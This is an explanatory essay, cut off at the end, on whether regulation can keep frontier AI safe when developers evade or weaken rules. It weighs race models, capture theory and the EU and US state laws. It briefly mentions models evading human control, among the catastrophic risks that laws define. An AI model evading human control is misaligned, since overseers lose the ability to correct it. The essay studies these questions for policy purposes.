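# Can regulation alone make AI safe when rivals evade or weaken the rules, and what would a culture of safety require?

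## The question and the rules now in force

AI safety regulation is the set of rules that public authorities make and enforce with penalties to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The newest rules apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have enacted such rules, and many of the companies have published their own safety promises. People disagree about how much law can achieve, mostly because the companies compete with one another, and so do the countries that host them.

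Suppose a law requires every developer to spend three months testing a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. One company complies, but a rival trains its model in a country without the law, tunes the model to do well on the required tests, or successfully lobbies to cut the testing period to three weeks. The rival releases first, wins the customers and has more money for its next model. The company that complied now has a reason to test less next time, and its government has a reason to relax the law rather than lose the industry.

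Some people conclude from stories like this that safety has to rest on shared norms and habits, because rivals will always find a way around a rule. Others think the story supports regulating by law. They argue that the careful company lost because nothing restrained its rival, and that a company that doesn't want to be restrained will ignore a norm even more easily than a law.

### Three readings of "regulation alone"

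The statement that regulation alone cannot make AI safe might mean that regulation is insufficient, futile, or harmful. People confuse these claims, although they require different evidence and lead to different advice.

Calling regulation insufficient means that law helps but something else is also needed. This is the easiest claim to accept, and California's legislators accepted it in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act's opening findings include the statement that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The quotation is from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a public database of AI legislation. Someone who thinks regulation insufficient has no reason to oppose the act. The remaining argument is over what to add to regulation and how much the addition can do.

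To say that regulation is futile is to say that companies weaken or escape it, and so behave much as they would have without it. If that is true, effort is better spent elsewhere. A rule that durably changed what a reluctant company did would be evidence against the claim.

Regulation does harm if it leaves people less safe than they would be without it. This could happen if the law slows careful companies and misses careless ones, or if the paperwork reassures a public that ought to be worried. A weak law can also displace a stronger one. In the United States, this is a current concern about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a proposed federal act that would preempt state rules for three years because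 states could not respond to new risks in the meantime. Fiefia has himself proposed a state law on safety protocols and incident reports. At the same event, Matt Schruers, who heads an industry association, warned that inconsistent state requirements fall hardest on small businesses. His warning is about harm to commerce, and it would take a further argument to connect it to safety.

It is hard to argue both that a rule is futile and that it does harm, because a rule that changes nobody's conduct can't slow the careful company down (though it could still falsely reassure the public). The story of the three-month test assumes a law that binds one company and misses another, so it supports the claim of harm rather than futility. For the same reason, evidence that some companies evade a rule doesn't settle much unless we also know what the other companies did.

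### The terms of the dispute

*Weakening* means changing a rule so that it demands less, whether by lobbying, amendment, delay or repeal. For example, New York's frontier AI law originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and an amendment cut both maximums by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The term implies nothing about motive. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

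*Evasion* means defeating a rule's purpose without changing the rule, by cheating, gaming a test or moving activity out of reach. It need not be illegal. For example, American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese developers got round them by renting computing power on those chips in overseas data centres. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, call this a loophole, which the US Commerce Department addressed with an interim rule on 16 November 2026.

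*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator or law serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. For example, an agency's staff might go easy on the companies they inspect because they expect to work for them next. Politicians also use the idea more loosely. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois AI law in July 2026, he explained the lack of a federal one by saying that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Proving that accusation would take evidence about whose interests the decisions served. It is easier to show that a rule was weakened, since anyone can compare the old text with the new. But a legislature may weaken a rule without being captured, because it decides the rule was badly drafted, and a captured rule can be strict if its main effect is to keep small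 competitors out.

In a *collective-action problem*, each party gains by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off. Two developers might both prefer that both test for three months, yet each does better by releasing early, whatever the other does.

A *norm* is a shared expectation about conduct that people enforce on one another, with or without a law. For example, software engineers often investigate a failure without blaming anyone, and colleagues will object if someone starts looking for a culprit. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe these "blameless postmortems" as common in industry and explain that they are used because people close to an accident are more honest when honesty won't hurt them.

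*Safety culture* means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats safety when no rule or inspector settles the matter. For example, an engineer reports a strange test result the night before a launch, and the organisation delays the launch, even though no procedure covered the case and nobody outside would have known.

### Culture in a company, an industry and a society

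"Culture" in this debate can refer to a single company, an industry or profession, or society at large, and a call for a culture of safety means something different in each case.

Inside a company, a culture of safety is about management, specifically who can stop a launch, whether bad news reaches the top, and what earns people a promotion. Law can govern some of this. SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The developer must send the employee who made the report monthly updates and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. But even an excellent culture at one company does not constrain its competitors.

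Across an industry or profession, the proposal is meant to influence competitors. Companies would hold one another to common standards, or engineers would carry the same professional expectations from one employer to the next. In the mild form, companies exchange information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share what they learn about risks, and Zhang and colleagues list OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among the members. A much stronger form is peer regulation, in which a body run by the industry inspects and disciplines companies.

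In society, culture means what customers, investors, journalists and voters will tolerate. The proposal is to change public expectations so that careless companies lose their reputation and business. Public concern is already considerable. In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 elections, which Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But voters act by electing legislators, who write laws, so culture at this level is at least as much a source of regulation as a substitute for it.

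A *culture-level alternative* is an arrangement in which norms within companies, across the industry and in society do most of what law would otherwise do. The claim that such an arrangement could work is far stronger than the claim that safety culture is valuable. One well-run company is evidence that safety culture is valuable, but it is very little evidence that norms could replace most regulation.

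### The main rules as of December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. The binding rules for frontier developers come from the European Union and from California, New York and Illinois. Of the three state laws, only California's is in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state laws as versions of a single template. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and reserve their heavier duties for "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack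 or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading human control.

Companies have also made voluntary commitments, which are safety promises that no law requires and that a company can withdraw. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported its contents in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Companies' own safety frameworks are also voluntary commitments. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and lists the safeguards that the company will apply once a model crosses it. Zhang and colleagues count twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025.

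| Rule and status | What it demands | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models (in force) | Technical documentation; for models with "systemic risk", also evaluation, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Frontier developers; the framework duty covers large ones only | $1 million per violation |
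| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Largely as California, with incident reports within 72 hours; no whistleblower rules | As California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028) | Largely as California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit | As California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
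| White House Accord (voluntary) | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | The six companies that signed | None |
| Companies' own safety frameworks (voluntary) | Test for dangerous capabilities; apply safeguards at set thresholds | The company that wrote the framework | None, except where a law enforces the framework |

The last cell of the table needs explaining because the state laws mix regulation with voluntary commitment. SB 53 lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must address, including its risk thresholds, its safeguards and the security of its models, but leaves the company to decide how much risk is too much. Once the company publishes its framework, breaking it is a violation, and the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The company may also rewrite the framework, and so end a commitment, provided it publishes the new version with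 a justification within 30 days.

Europe combines binding and voluntary rules differently. The AI Act's duties are binding, but developers can show that they meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that don't sign must show compliance another way. Signatories need a safety framework much like the American ones. The Code covers large-scale manipulation of people as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The European rules also apply to smaller models. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* gives their computing threshold as 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and regulators can designate models below it individually. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any of the state laws.

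China has binding rules too. Since 2023 its regulators have required providers of public-facing generative AI that could sway public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. According to Zhang and colleagues, these assessments deal mainly with content and information security, and catastrophic risks appear mostly in non-binding guidance. In the United States, the federal government tests some frontier models before release, but under voluntary agreements with the companies.

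The maximum penalties are much larger in Europe than in California. A company just over the $500 million revenue threshold that paid California's maximum for one violation would lose about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. In Europe, the same company could face a fine of €15 million, or around 3 percent. California's civil penalty applies only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a report and disclose incidents, but the Attorney General cannot seek that penalty if it doesn't.

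## The argument that rivals will weaken or evade any rule

A company that could lose 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for breaking California's law might decide that being first to market is worth more. People who expect AI rules to fail start from calculations like this, and their argument has four steps.

First, safety work takes time. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes weeks in which a developer could be selling it, and fixing any problems the tests find takes longer still. Some safety work is profitable, since customers want a model that follows instructions. The argument concerns the rest, mainly precautions that guard against rare disasters and that customers would never notice.

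The second step is that rivals gain by skipping this work. How much they gain depends on the value of being first. A developer that releases a month late might lose only a month's sales, but it loses far more if the leading company can use its revenue and its best model to build the next one. Even a developer willing to test for three months may cut the time to three weeks because it suspects that its rival will.

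Third, the companies have more money and knowledge than their regulators. They use the money to hire lobbyists and lawyers. A regulator can't easily write or check a rule about a system it doesn't understand, so it relies on the companies to explain what is feasible. California's law already leaves each large developer to set its own risk thresholds.

The last step in the argument is that AI development can move to another country. A developer can rent computing power there, as Chinese companies did to get round American export controls, and then sell the finished model over the internet.

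If all this is right, developers have a motive to escape safety rules, the influence to weaken them, and somewhere else to go if that fails. The 2026 Financial Times column *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake* reaches this conclusion, arguing that companies fight every attempt at regulation and usually win, that outsiders know too little about AI even to push for rules, and that technology companies act globally while states don't. It also claims that voters aren't pressing politicians on AI, which looks doubtful after the exit poll from the November 2026 elections.

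The step about moving holds for only some rules. A developer can escape a rule about training by training elsewhere. But the EU AI Act applies to anyone who provides a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the data centre is, so a company can escape it only by giving up its European customers. Some companies could do that, but it would be expensive. The step about money and knowledge has a much longer literature behind it.

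### Stigler's theory of regulation

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. He treated regulation as a product that politicians supply in return for support. Industries want it because it lets them use the government's power to compel people, which no company has.

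The theory has to explain why voters, who greatly outnumber companies, let this happen. Suppose that relaxing a safety rule is worth $100 million a year to each of five companies, and that it exposes each of 300 million people to extra risk that they would pay $5 a year to avoid. The companies gain $500 million a year and the public loses $1.5 billion, so the change does more harm than good. But because the gains are concentrated and the losses dispersed, each company has good reason to spend millions on getting the change, while hardly anyone will give up an afternoon to save $5. Voters also can't vote on the rule by itself, only for representatives who decide hundreds of questions, and most voters will never hear of this one. Carrigan and Coglianese's review of the article and its influence, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, connects this reasoning to Mancur Olson's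 earlier work on collective action.

Frontier AI seems to fit the theory well. Only a few developers build it, each with a great deal of money at stake, while the risk of a catastrophe falls on everyone.

However, Stigler's best-known claim goes further than his evidence. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that businesses often oppose costly rules and lose. Consumer and environmental protections spread in the United States despite industry opposition. The government also deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade of Stigler's article, which is hard to explain if those industries had acquired the rules for their own benefit. His statistics were thin, and they also fit the rival view that states regulated where the public most needed it. Stigler did accept that large industries don't always get what they want.

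Sam Peltzman, another economist, turned the theory into a formal model in 1976 and changed its prediction. In his version, a regulator wants political support from both consumers and the industry, so it gives neither side everything it wants. The likely result is a compromise that still imposes some burden on the industry. Such a compromise would make AI regulation insufficient rather than futile. The claim that regulation is futile depends on Stigler's original version, which is less well supported than Peltzman's. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) similarly grants that the evidence of political distortion is overwhelming but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it is meant to fix.

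### Strict rules as a barrier to newcomers

Capture can also produce rules that are too strict. Stigler argued that an industry with political power would seek regulation rather than cash because newcomers would come to share the cash, while a rule that keeps them out protects the profits of existing companies. He hypothesized that every industry with enough political power "will seek to control entry".

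A safety rule can hurt newcomers without mentioning them. If complying costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue can easily afford it, while a startup may have to close. The established company might then lobby for the rule and say it is acting in the public interest.

In October 2025, the White House official David Sacks accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging startups, according to Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected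 the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman sided with the company, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and startup investors have their own interest in light rules.

It's hard to tell from outside whether Anthropic supports regulation to keep out small competitors, but anyone can read the laws. California, New York and Illinois all reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that wanted to keep out small competitors would have asked for roughly the opposite. Most startups also train models using far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the laws don't apply to them. The accusation would be stronger if the laws required a licence to train a large model, since a newcomer would have to meet that cost before it had any revenue.

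A rule may be good even if it burdens small companies more than large ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the examples of American drug approval and the 2010 bank reforms. Large firms can bear the compliance costs of both much more easily than small firms can, even if the rules improve health or financial safety on balance. So a safety law's burden on startups isn't enough to show regulatory capture.

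Using both versions of the theory at once also makes capture impossible to disprove, because lax rules then count as evidence that the industry has weakened the law, and strict rules as evidence that incumbents are excluding newcomers. Anyone who alleges capture should say in advance what an uncaptured rule would look like. One reasonable candidate is a rule that burdens the largest companies most and that they can't easily rewrite. California's law meets the first condition but meets the second less fully, because a developer can revise its own framework.

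### A model of the race

Stigler's theory addresses how an industry gets the rule it wants, but not how much developers would neglect safety without a rule, or what would happen if a rule bound only some of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that helps answer both questions.

In a simple model of an AI race, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is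 as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of succeeding and it values success at 1. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the leader's chance of success multiplied by what the follower thinks of that success. So the follower overtakes only if

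*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*),

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can be as careful as Δ/*e* without tempting the follower to overtake. If it is any more careful, it loses the race. (When Δ/*e* is greater than 1, the leader simply takes full precautions.)

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader holds a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of a disaster is 80 percent. The leader would much prefer to be safer, but the follower is too close behind.

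More teams usually means a smaller lead, and so more danger. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper's formula gives an average chance of disaster of two thirds for two teams and five sixths for five. Information also raises the risk. When neither of two teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the chance falls from two thirds to one half. This result is slightly awkward for transparency laws, although the harmful information in the model is about capability. The model doesn't cover publishing what safeguards a company uses.

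Armstrong and colleagues did not model regulation. The cases below add a legal minimum safety level to their model and are not results from the paper. The lead is still 0.2, enmity is still 1, and ties go to the leader.

| Legal minimum | Whom it binds | Who wins | Winner's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Leader | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | Both teams | Leader | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | Leader only | Follower | Just under 0.3 |
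| 0.3 | Leader only | Follower | Just under 0.1 |

When a minimum safety level of 0.5 applies to both teams, the leader can go up to 0.7 because the follower can't legally drop low enough to overtake. This reduces the chance of disaster from 80 percent to 30 percent. If the minimum applies only to the leader, and the leader does no more than the law requires, the follower wins by choosing a level just under 0.3. The careful company obeys the law and loses, as in the example of the three-month test.

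Yet the evader in that case is safer than the leader would have been with no rule, because the rule slowed the leader so much that the follower could win while still taking some precautions. With a minimum of 0.3, the follower has to go below 0.1 to win, which is less than half the safety level of the unregulated race. With these numbers, regulation makes the outcome more dangerous when the rule is lenient, with a minimum between 0.2 and 0.4, and only the leader obeys it. The better result for the strict rule depends on there being only one evader. If a second were close behind the first, the two would undercut each other and safety would fall again.

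Lower enmity also raises safety. If *e* is 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5 without any rule. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

The model leaves out a lot. It has one race with one prize, and each unit of safety reduces capability by exactly one unit. Real companies release one AI system after another and can lose customers after an accident, which gives them a reason for care that the model omits. The model still shows that a close race can push a team well below the level of safety it would choose for itself, and that the effect of a rule depends heavily on whom it binds. Whether a law can bind everyone who matters has to be settled with evidence from outside the model.

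### When regulation helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) used a different kind of model in *To regulate or not* to ask when restraining a race leaves the racers better off. Their developers meet in pairs, race over many rounds, and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. A careful developer earns less in each round because of its precautions. A careless one moves faster but risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

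In a short race for a very large prize, the result depends on how many times faster a careless developer is, *v*, and the risk that carelessness leads to a setback, *p*. If everyone is careless, everyone reaches the prize *v* times as fast but keeps it only with probability 1 − *p*. The group therefore does better when everyone is careful if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*v*, which is about 33 percent when *v* is 1.5. But developers don't become careful until *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*v*), or about 78 percent for the same *v*, because a careless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize instead of half.

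Regulation helps only when the risk is between those two figures, a range that Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. When the risk is higher, developers are careful even without a rule, and when it is lower, a rule does the group more harm than good. The zone grows as more developers join the race, because it becomes more likely that a careless one will win.

In a long race, the final prize is so distant that developers depend on what they earn along the way. Under some conditions, they are then too careful, and the group would gain if a regulator encouraged them to take more risk.

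These results count only the developers' own earnings. An extension of the model includes setbacks that hurt the other racers too, but it still leaves out the public. If an AI accident could kill people who have no share in the prize, caution could be worthwhile at risks well below 33 percent. The model therefore gives little reason to oppose rules meant to prevent catastrophes.

The model does support the pessimists in one respect. In each round, a careless developer may be caught, and if so it earns nothing for that round. In the short race, this risk doesn't change either boundary, because the lost earnings are tiny compared with the final prize. A $1 million penalty could be weak for the same reason if a company expects the winner to earn many billions. In the long race, however, detection matters a great deal.

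### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main regressions cover 338. Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid more, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20 percent chance of ending each round.

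The player who got furthest won a prize worth £2, but a winner could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The hypotheses the researchers registered in advance failed. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but participants in both groups chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time. People's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either. A group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which the researchers added later, chose unsafe development more often, at 64 percent.

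The clearest of the other patterns they found was that people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so, as the pessimists predict. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds more than doubled. But this analysis was exploratory, and in the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, the effect was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

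The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, falling behind was associated with more unsafe choices, but the association was significant only if the regression also included each player's first move (p = 0.048, compared with 0.113 without it). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimated association was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations do not show that one round's choice caused the next.

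Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with language models in place of people. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for one model to 83 percent for another, with humans at 56 percent. In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect. When the researchers tested one small model's understanding of the game, it recalled the rules almost perfectly but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for human participants in this game, let alone for companies.

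Even the human results are only a loose guide to how companies would behave. Participants could earn a bonus of at most £5, and made each choice alone within two minutes. A frontier developer has investors, lawyers and a reputation. Its accidents can also hurt people outside the race, whereas a setback in the game hurt only the winner. And because every participant had a rival, we can't tell from the experiment how much more safely people would have played without one.

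The game can show only that people with no unusual taste for risk will often choose the unsafe option when it is faster and pays more, even if they could lose everything by winning that way. This supports the claim that a race tempts developers to skip safety work. But the game had no safety rule for players to weaken or evade, so we can't infer from it whether a law could hold developers back.

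## The argument that regulation is the necessary first step

People who want law to come first usually agree that competition tempts developers to skip safety work, but they see this as a reason to regulate. If competition can push a company below the level of safety it would choose for itself, appeals to its conscience won't achieve much, and someone outside the competition has to set a minimum.

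The best-known version of this argument is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, released in 2023 and published in *Science* in 2024. They want governments to require rigorous risk assessments with enforceable consequences, and to place the burden on developers to show that their plans are safe. They also want governments to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. They expect that without such rules, companies, militaries and governments will cut corners to get ahead. Most of the 25 authors are academics, though several have ties to AI companies.

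*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested in 2024, makes a more cautious version of the argument. It takes no position on any bill, but recommends that developers publish information about their safety practices, that independent experts check that information, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of accidents.

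Many American AI companies have acknowledged a need for transparency too, as Bommasani and colleagues note. Companies also have self-interested reasons to ask for rules. A developer that already tests for months loses little from a rule requiring such testing, and gains if the rule slows a rival. It may also prefer one national rule to several state ones. The companies may still be right, but their support is poor evidence that a rule is strict enough.

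### Binding the least willing

The company most likely to cause a disaster may never make a voluntary commitment, or may withdraw one just when keeping it becomes expensive. A law applies to that company whether it agrees or not.

Bengio and colleagues see a use for voluntary commitments until regulation is ready. Companies would state in advance which safeguards they will apply if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. Regulators would then draw on the best of these commitments to set standards for everyone.

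Seat belts followed a similar path. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the American government required belts in all new cars from 1968, over the car industry's opposition. Bommasani and colleagues cite an official estimate that seat belts have saved more than 8,900 American lives a year over four decades. They add that a government can regulate cars within its borders much more easily than software. The argument for law is therefore strongest where a reluctant company needs access to the regulated market, as it does under the EU AI Act.

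A rule that applies to every company also helps those that want to be careful. In the race model, a legal minimum safety standard for both teams let the leading team be far more careful. Similarly, a manager who wants three months of testing can more easily defend the delay to investors if every competitor faces the same delay.

Publicity might strengthen this effect. Bommasani and colleagues expect a "race to the top" if companies must disclose their safety practices and independent experts verify them, because anyone could then see which companies were doing less. But this works only if customers, investors or officials act on this information.

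Companies that try to cooperate without a law may also violate antitrust rules. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that developers take this risk when they share safety information directly, and concludes that they need a government or private intermediary. The risk can't be prohibitive, since members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange some information. But an agreement among rivals to delay their products would be harder to defend than an exchange of test results.

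Careful companies benefit from the rule only if it also binds careless ones, as in the race model. Someone who defends regulation because it levels the competition therefore has to show that it can be enforced against the least willing competitor.

### Supplying the facts

Courts, insurers, customers and journalists can put pressure on a careless company, but only if they know what it did. Bommasani and colleagues report that major AI developers averaged 31 percent on a 2024 index for openness about how they reduce risks, and 15 percent for openness about the effects of their models in use. They conclude that the industry has no settled norm of transparency.

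They use the tobacco industry to show what can happen when companies keep such knowledge to themselves. Cigarette companies confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while paying for publicity that stressed uncertainty. Lawsuits eventually exposed the evidence, but the main settlement came in 1998, 34 years after the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer.

Negligence lawsuits are an alternative to regulation, since American courts can punish negligence without a law specific to AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugboats lacked one. The court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a voluntary AI safety standard might help a court decide what a reasonable developer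 would have done. But the injured party has to find out what the developer did, and Kierans and colleagues argue that the industry's secrecy makes this difficult. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

Employees often know about problems first. In a 2014 survey of fraud in organisations, tips uncovered 42.2 percent of cases, while law enforcement uncovered only 2.2 percent. Fraud differs from unsafe AI development, but in both, insiders can see things that inspectors can't.

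A company's promise to listen to its employees may not protect someone who embarrasses it, so supporters of regulation want legal protection for whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that existing whistleblower laws often cover only reports of illegal acts. A company can violate its own safety policy without breaking the law. California's SB 53 narrows this gap by making it illegal for large developers to violate their published safety frameworks.

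Many developers' terms of service prohibit outside researchers from doing safety research on their models, and researchers who ignore the terms risk losing access or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection.

Mandatory accident reports would add information about what happens after a model is released. Bommasani and colleagues call a reporting system a "critical first step" towards weighing the benefits and costs of regulation. This is the least demanding way for law to come first, because a government would collect the facts without yet deciding how companies must build their models. If the reports revealed little danger, it could choose not to regulate further.

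### How law and norms affect each other

The fourth argument is that law can create the norms that people hope will replace it, though it can also fail badly at this. Louis XIII of France outlawed duelling in 1626, and he and his successor executed officers who took part. Yet French officers fought an estimated 10,000 duels in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign, with more than 4,000 deaths. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2014) attributes the failure largely to witnesses, who shared the duellists' code and didn't report them.

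In their model, each person chooses how far to go in some harmful behaviour, from 0 to 1, and then meets a partner at random. For an AI developer, the number could stand for how much safety work it skips. A person who prefers level *θ*, chooses *B* and meets a partner who chooses *B*′ suffers a loss of

*a*(*B* − *θ*)² + (1 − *a*)(*B* − *B*′)²,

plus some harm from the partner's behaviour. The first term is the cost of departing from one's own preference and the second is the cost of a mismatch with the partner. When *a* is small, people mostly want to match whoever they deal with.

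A law forbids behaviour above some cap. The government notices a violation with probability *η*. If it doesn't, the violator's partner can report it, but only if the partner is complying, because an investigation would expose the partner's violations too. The government fines anyone caught and forces their behaviour down to the cap.

In the basic version of the model, a partner who complies always wants to report a violator, because reporting reduces both the harm and the mismatch. If a share *q* of people comply, the chance of catching a violator is *η* + (1 − *η*)*q*, where *η* is the share of violations the government notices itself. If *η* is 5 percent, a violator's chance of being caught is about 90 percent when 90 percent of people comply and about 15 percent when only 10 percent do, with the same law and the same inspectors. High and low compliance can each sustain themselves, since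 people comply when they expect others to comply and report, and only a large enough fine rules out low compliance.

A stricter law can therefore backfire. It turns some people who would have complied into violators, and they stop reporting others, so violating becomes safer and still more people do it. The effect reverses if a partner's behaviour is harmful enough, because people then comply so that they can report it. A higher fine reduces the number of violators, but those who remain commit more serious violations because they expect to deal with more extreme partners.

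To study change over time, Acemoglu and Jackson have each new generation interact with the one before it. The older generation keeps its habits and is exempt from any change in the law. As an illustration, with numbers that are not from their article, suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and cares only about matching a partner, the government notices 5 percent of violations, and the fine is 0.5.

| Change in the cap | Cost of complying | Expected cost of violating | What newcomers do |
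|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.2 at once | 0.090 | 0.030 | Violate |
| From 0.5 to 0.35 | 0.023 | 0.026 | Comply |
| From 0.35 to 0.2, a generation later | 0.023 | 0.026 | Comply |

When the cap drops to 0.2 in one step, a newcomer who complies has a mismatch of 0.3 with an older partner, which means a loss of 0.3², or 0.09. A newcomer who stays at 0.5 matches the older partner, who doesn't want to report the violation because that would create a mismatch. The newcomer's only risk is a 5 percent chance that the government notices, so violating carries a smaller expected loss than complying. The next generation then deals with violators, who can't report anyone. Two smaller cuts reach the same cap with full compliance, because each requires newcomers to depart only a little from what their partners do.

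Acemoglu and Jackson prove this contrast only under narrow conditions. People must care strongly about matching others, newcomers must look only to the generation before them, and government enforcement must be weak. If the government in the example noticed 20 percent of violations, violating would have an expected cost of 0.118, and even the sudden change would work. A regulator that can't inspect much therefore has to tighten the law more slowly than one with many inspectors.

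The model fits AI companies imperfectly. The person most likely to report a developer is an employee, who may have done nothing wrong. But an engineer who approved the skipped tests would have the same reason to keep quiet as a violator in the model. The model also leaves out retaliation against people who report, which is the main reason for whistleblower laws.

California holds each company to a framework the company wrote itself. On this account, that looks like a sensible start because it requires little beyond current practice. Bengio and colleagues propose a riskier approach, in which strict requirements take effect automatically when AI reaches certain levels of ability. If AI advanced suddenly, the law would tighten abruptly, and it might fail unless the regulator could detect violations itself. Companies would at least know the requirements in advance and could prepare.

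### Smoking in Irish pubs

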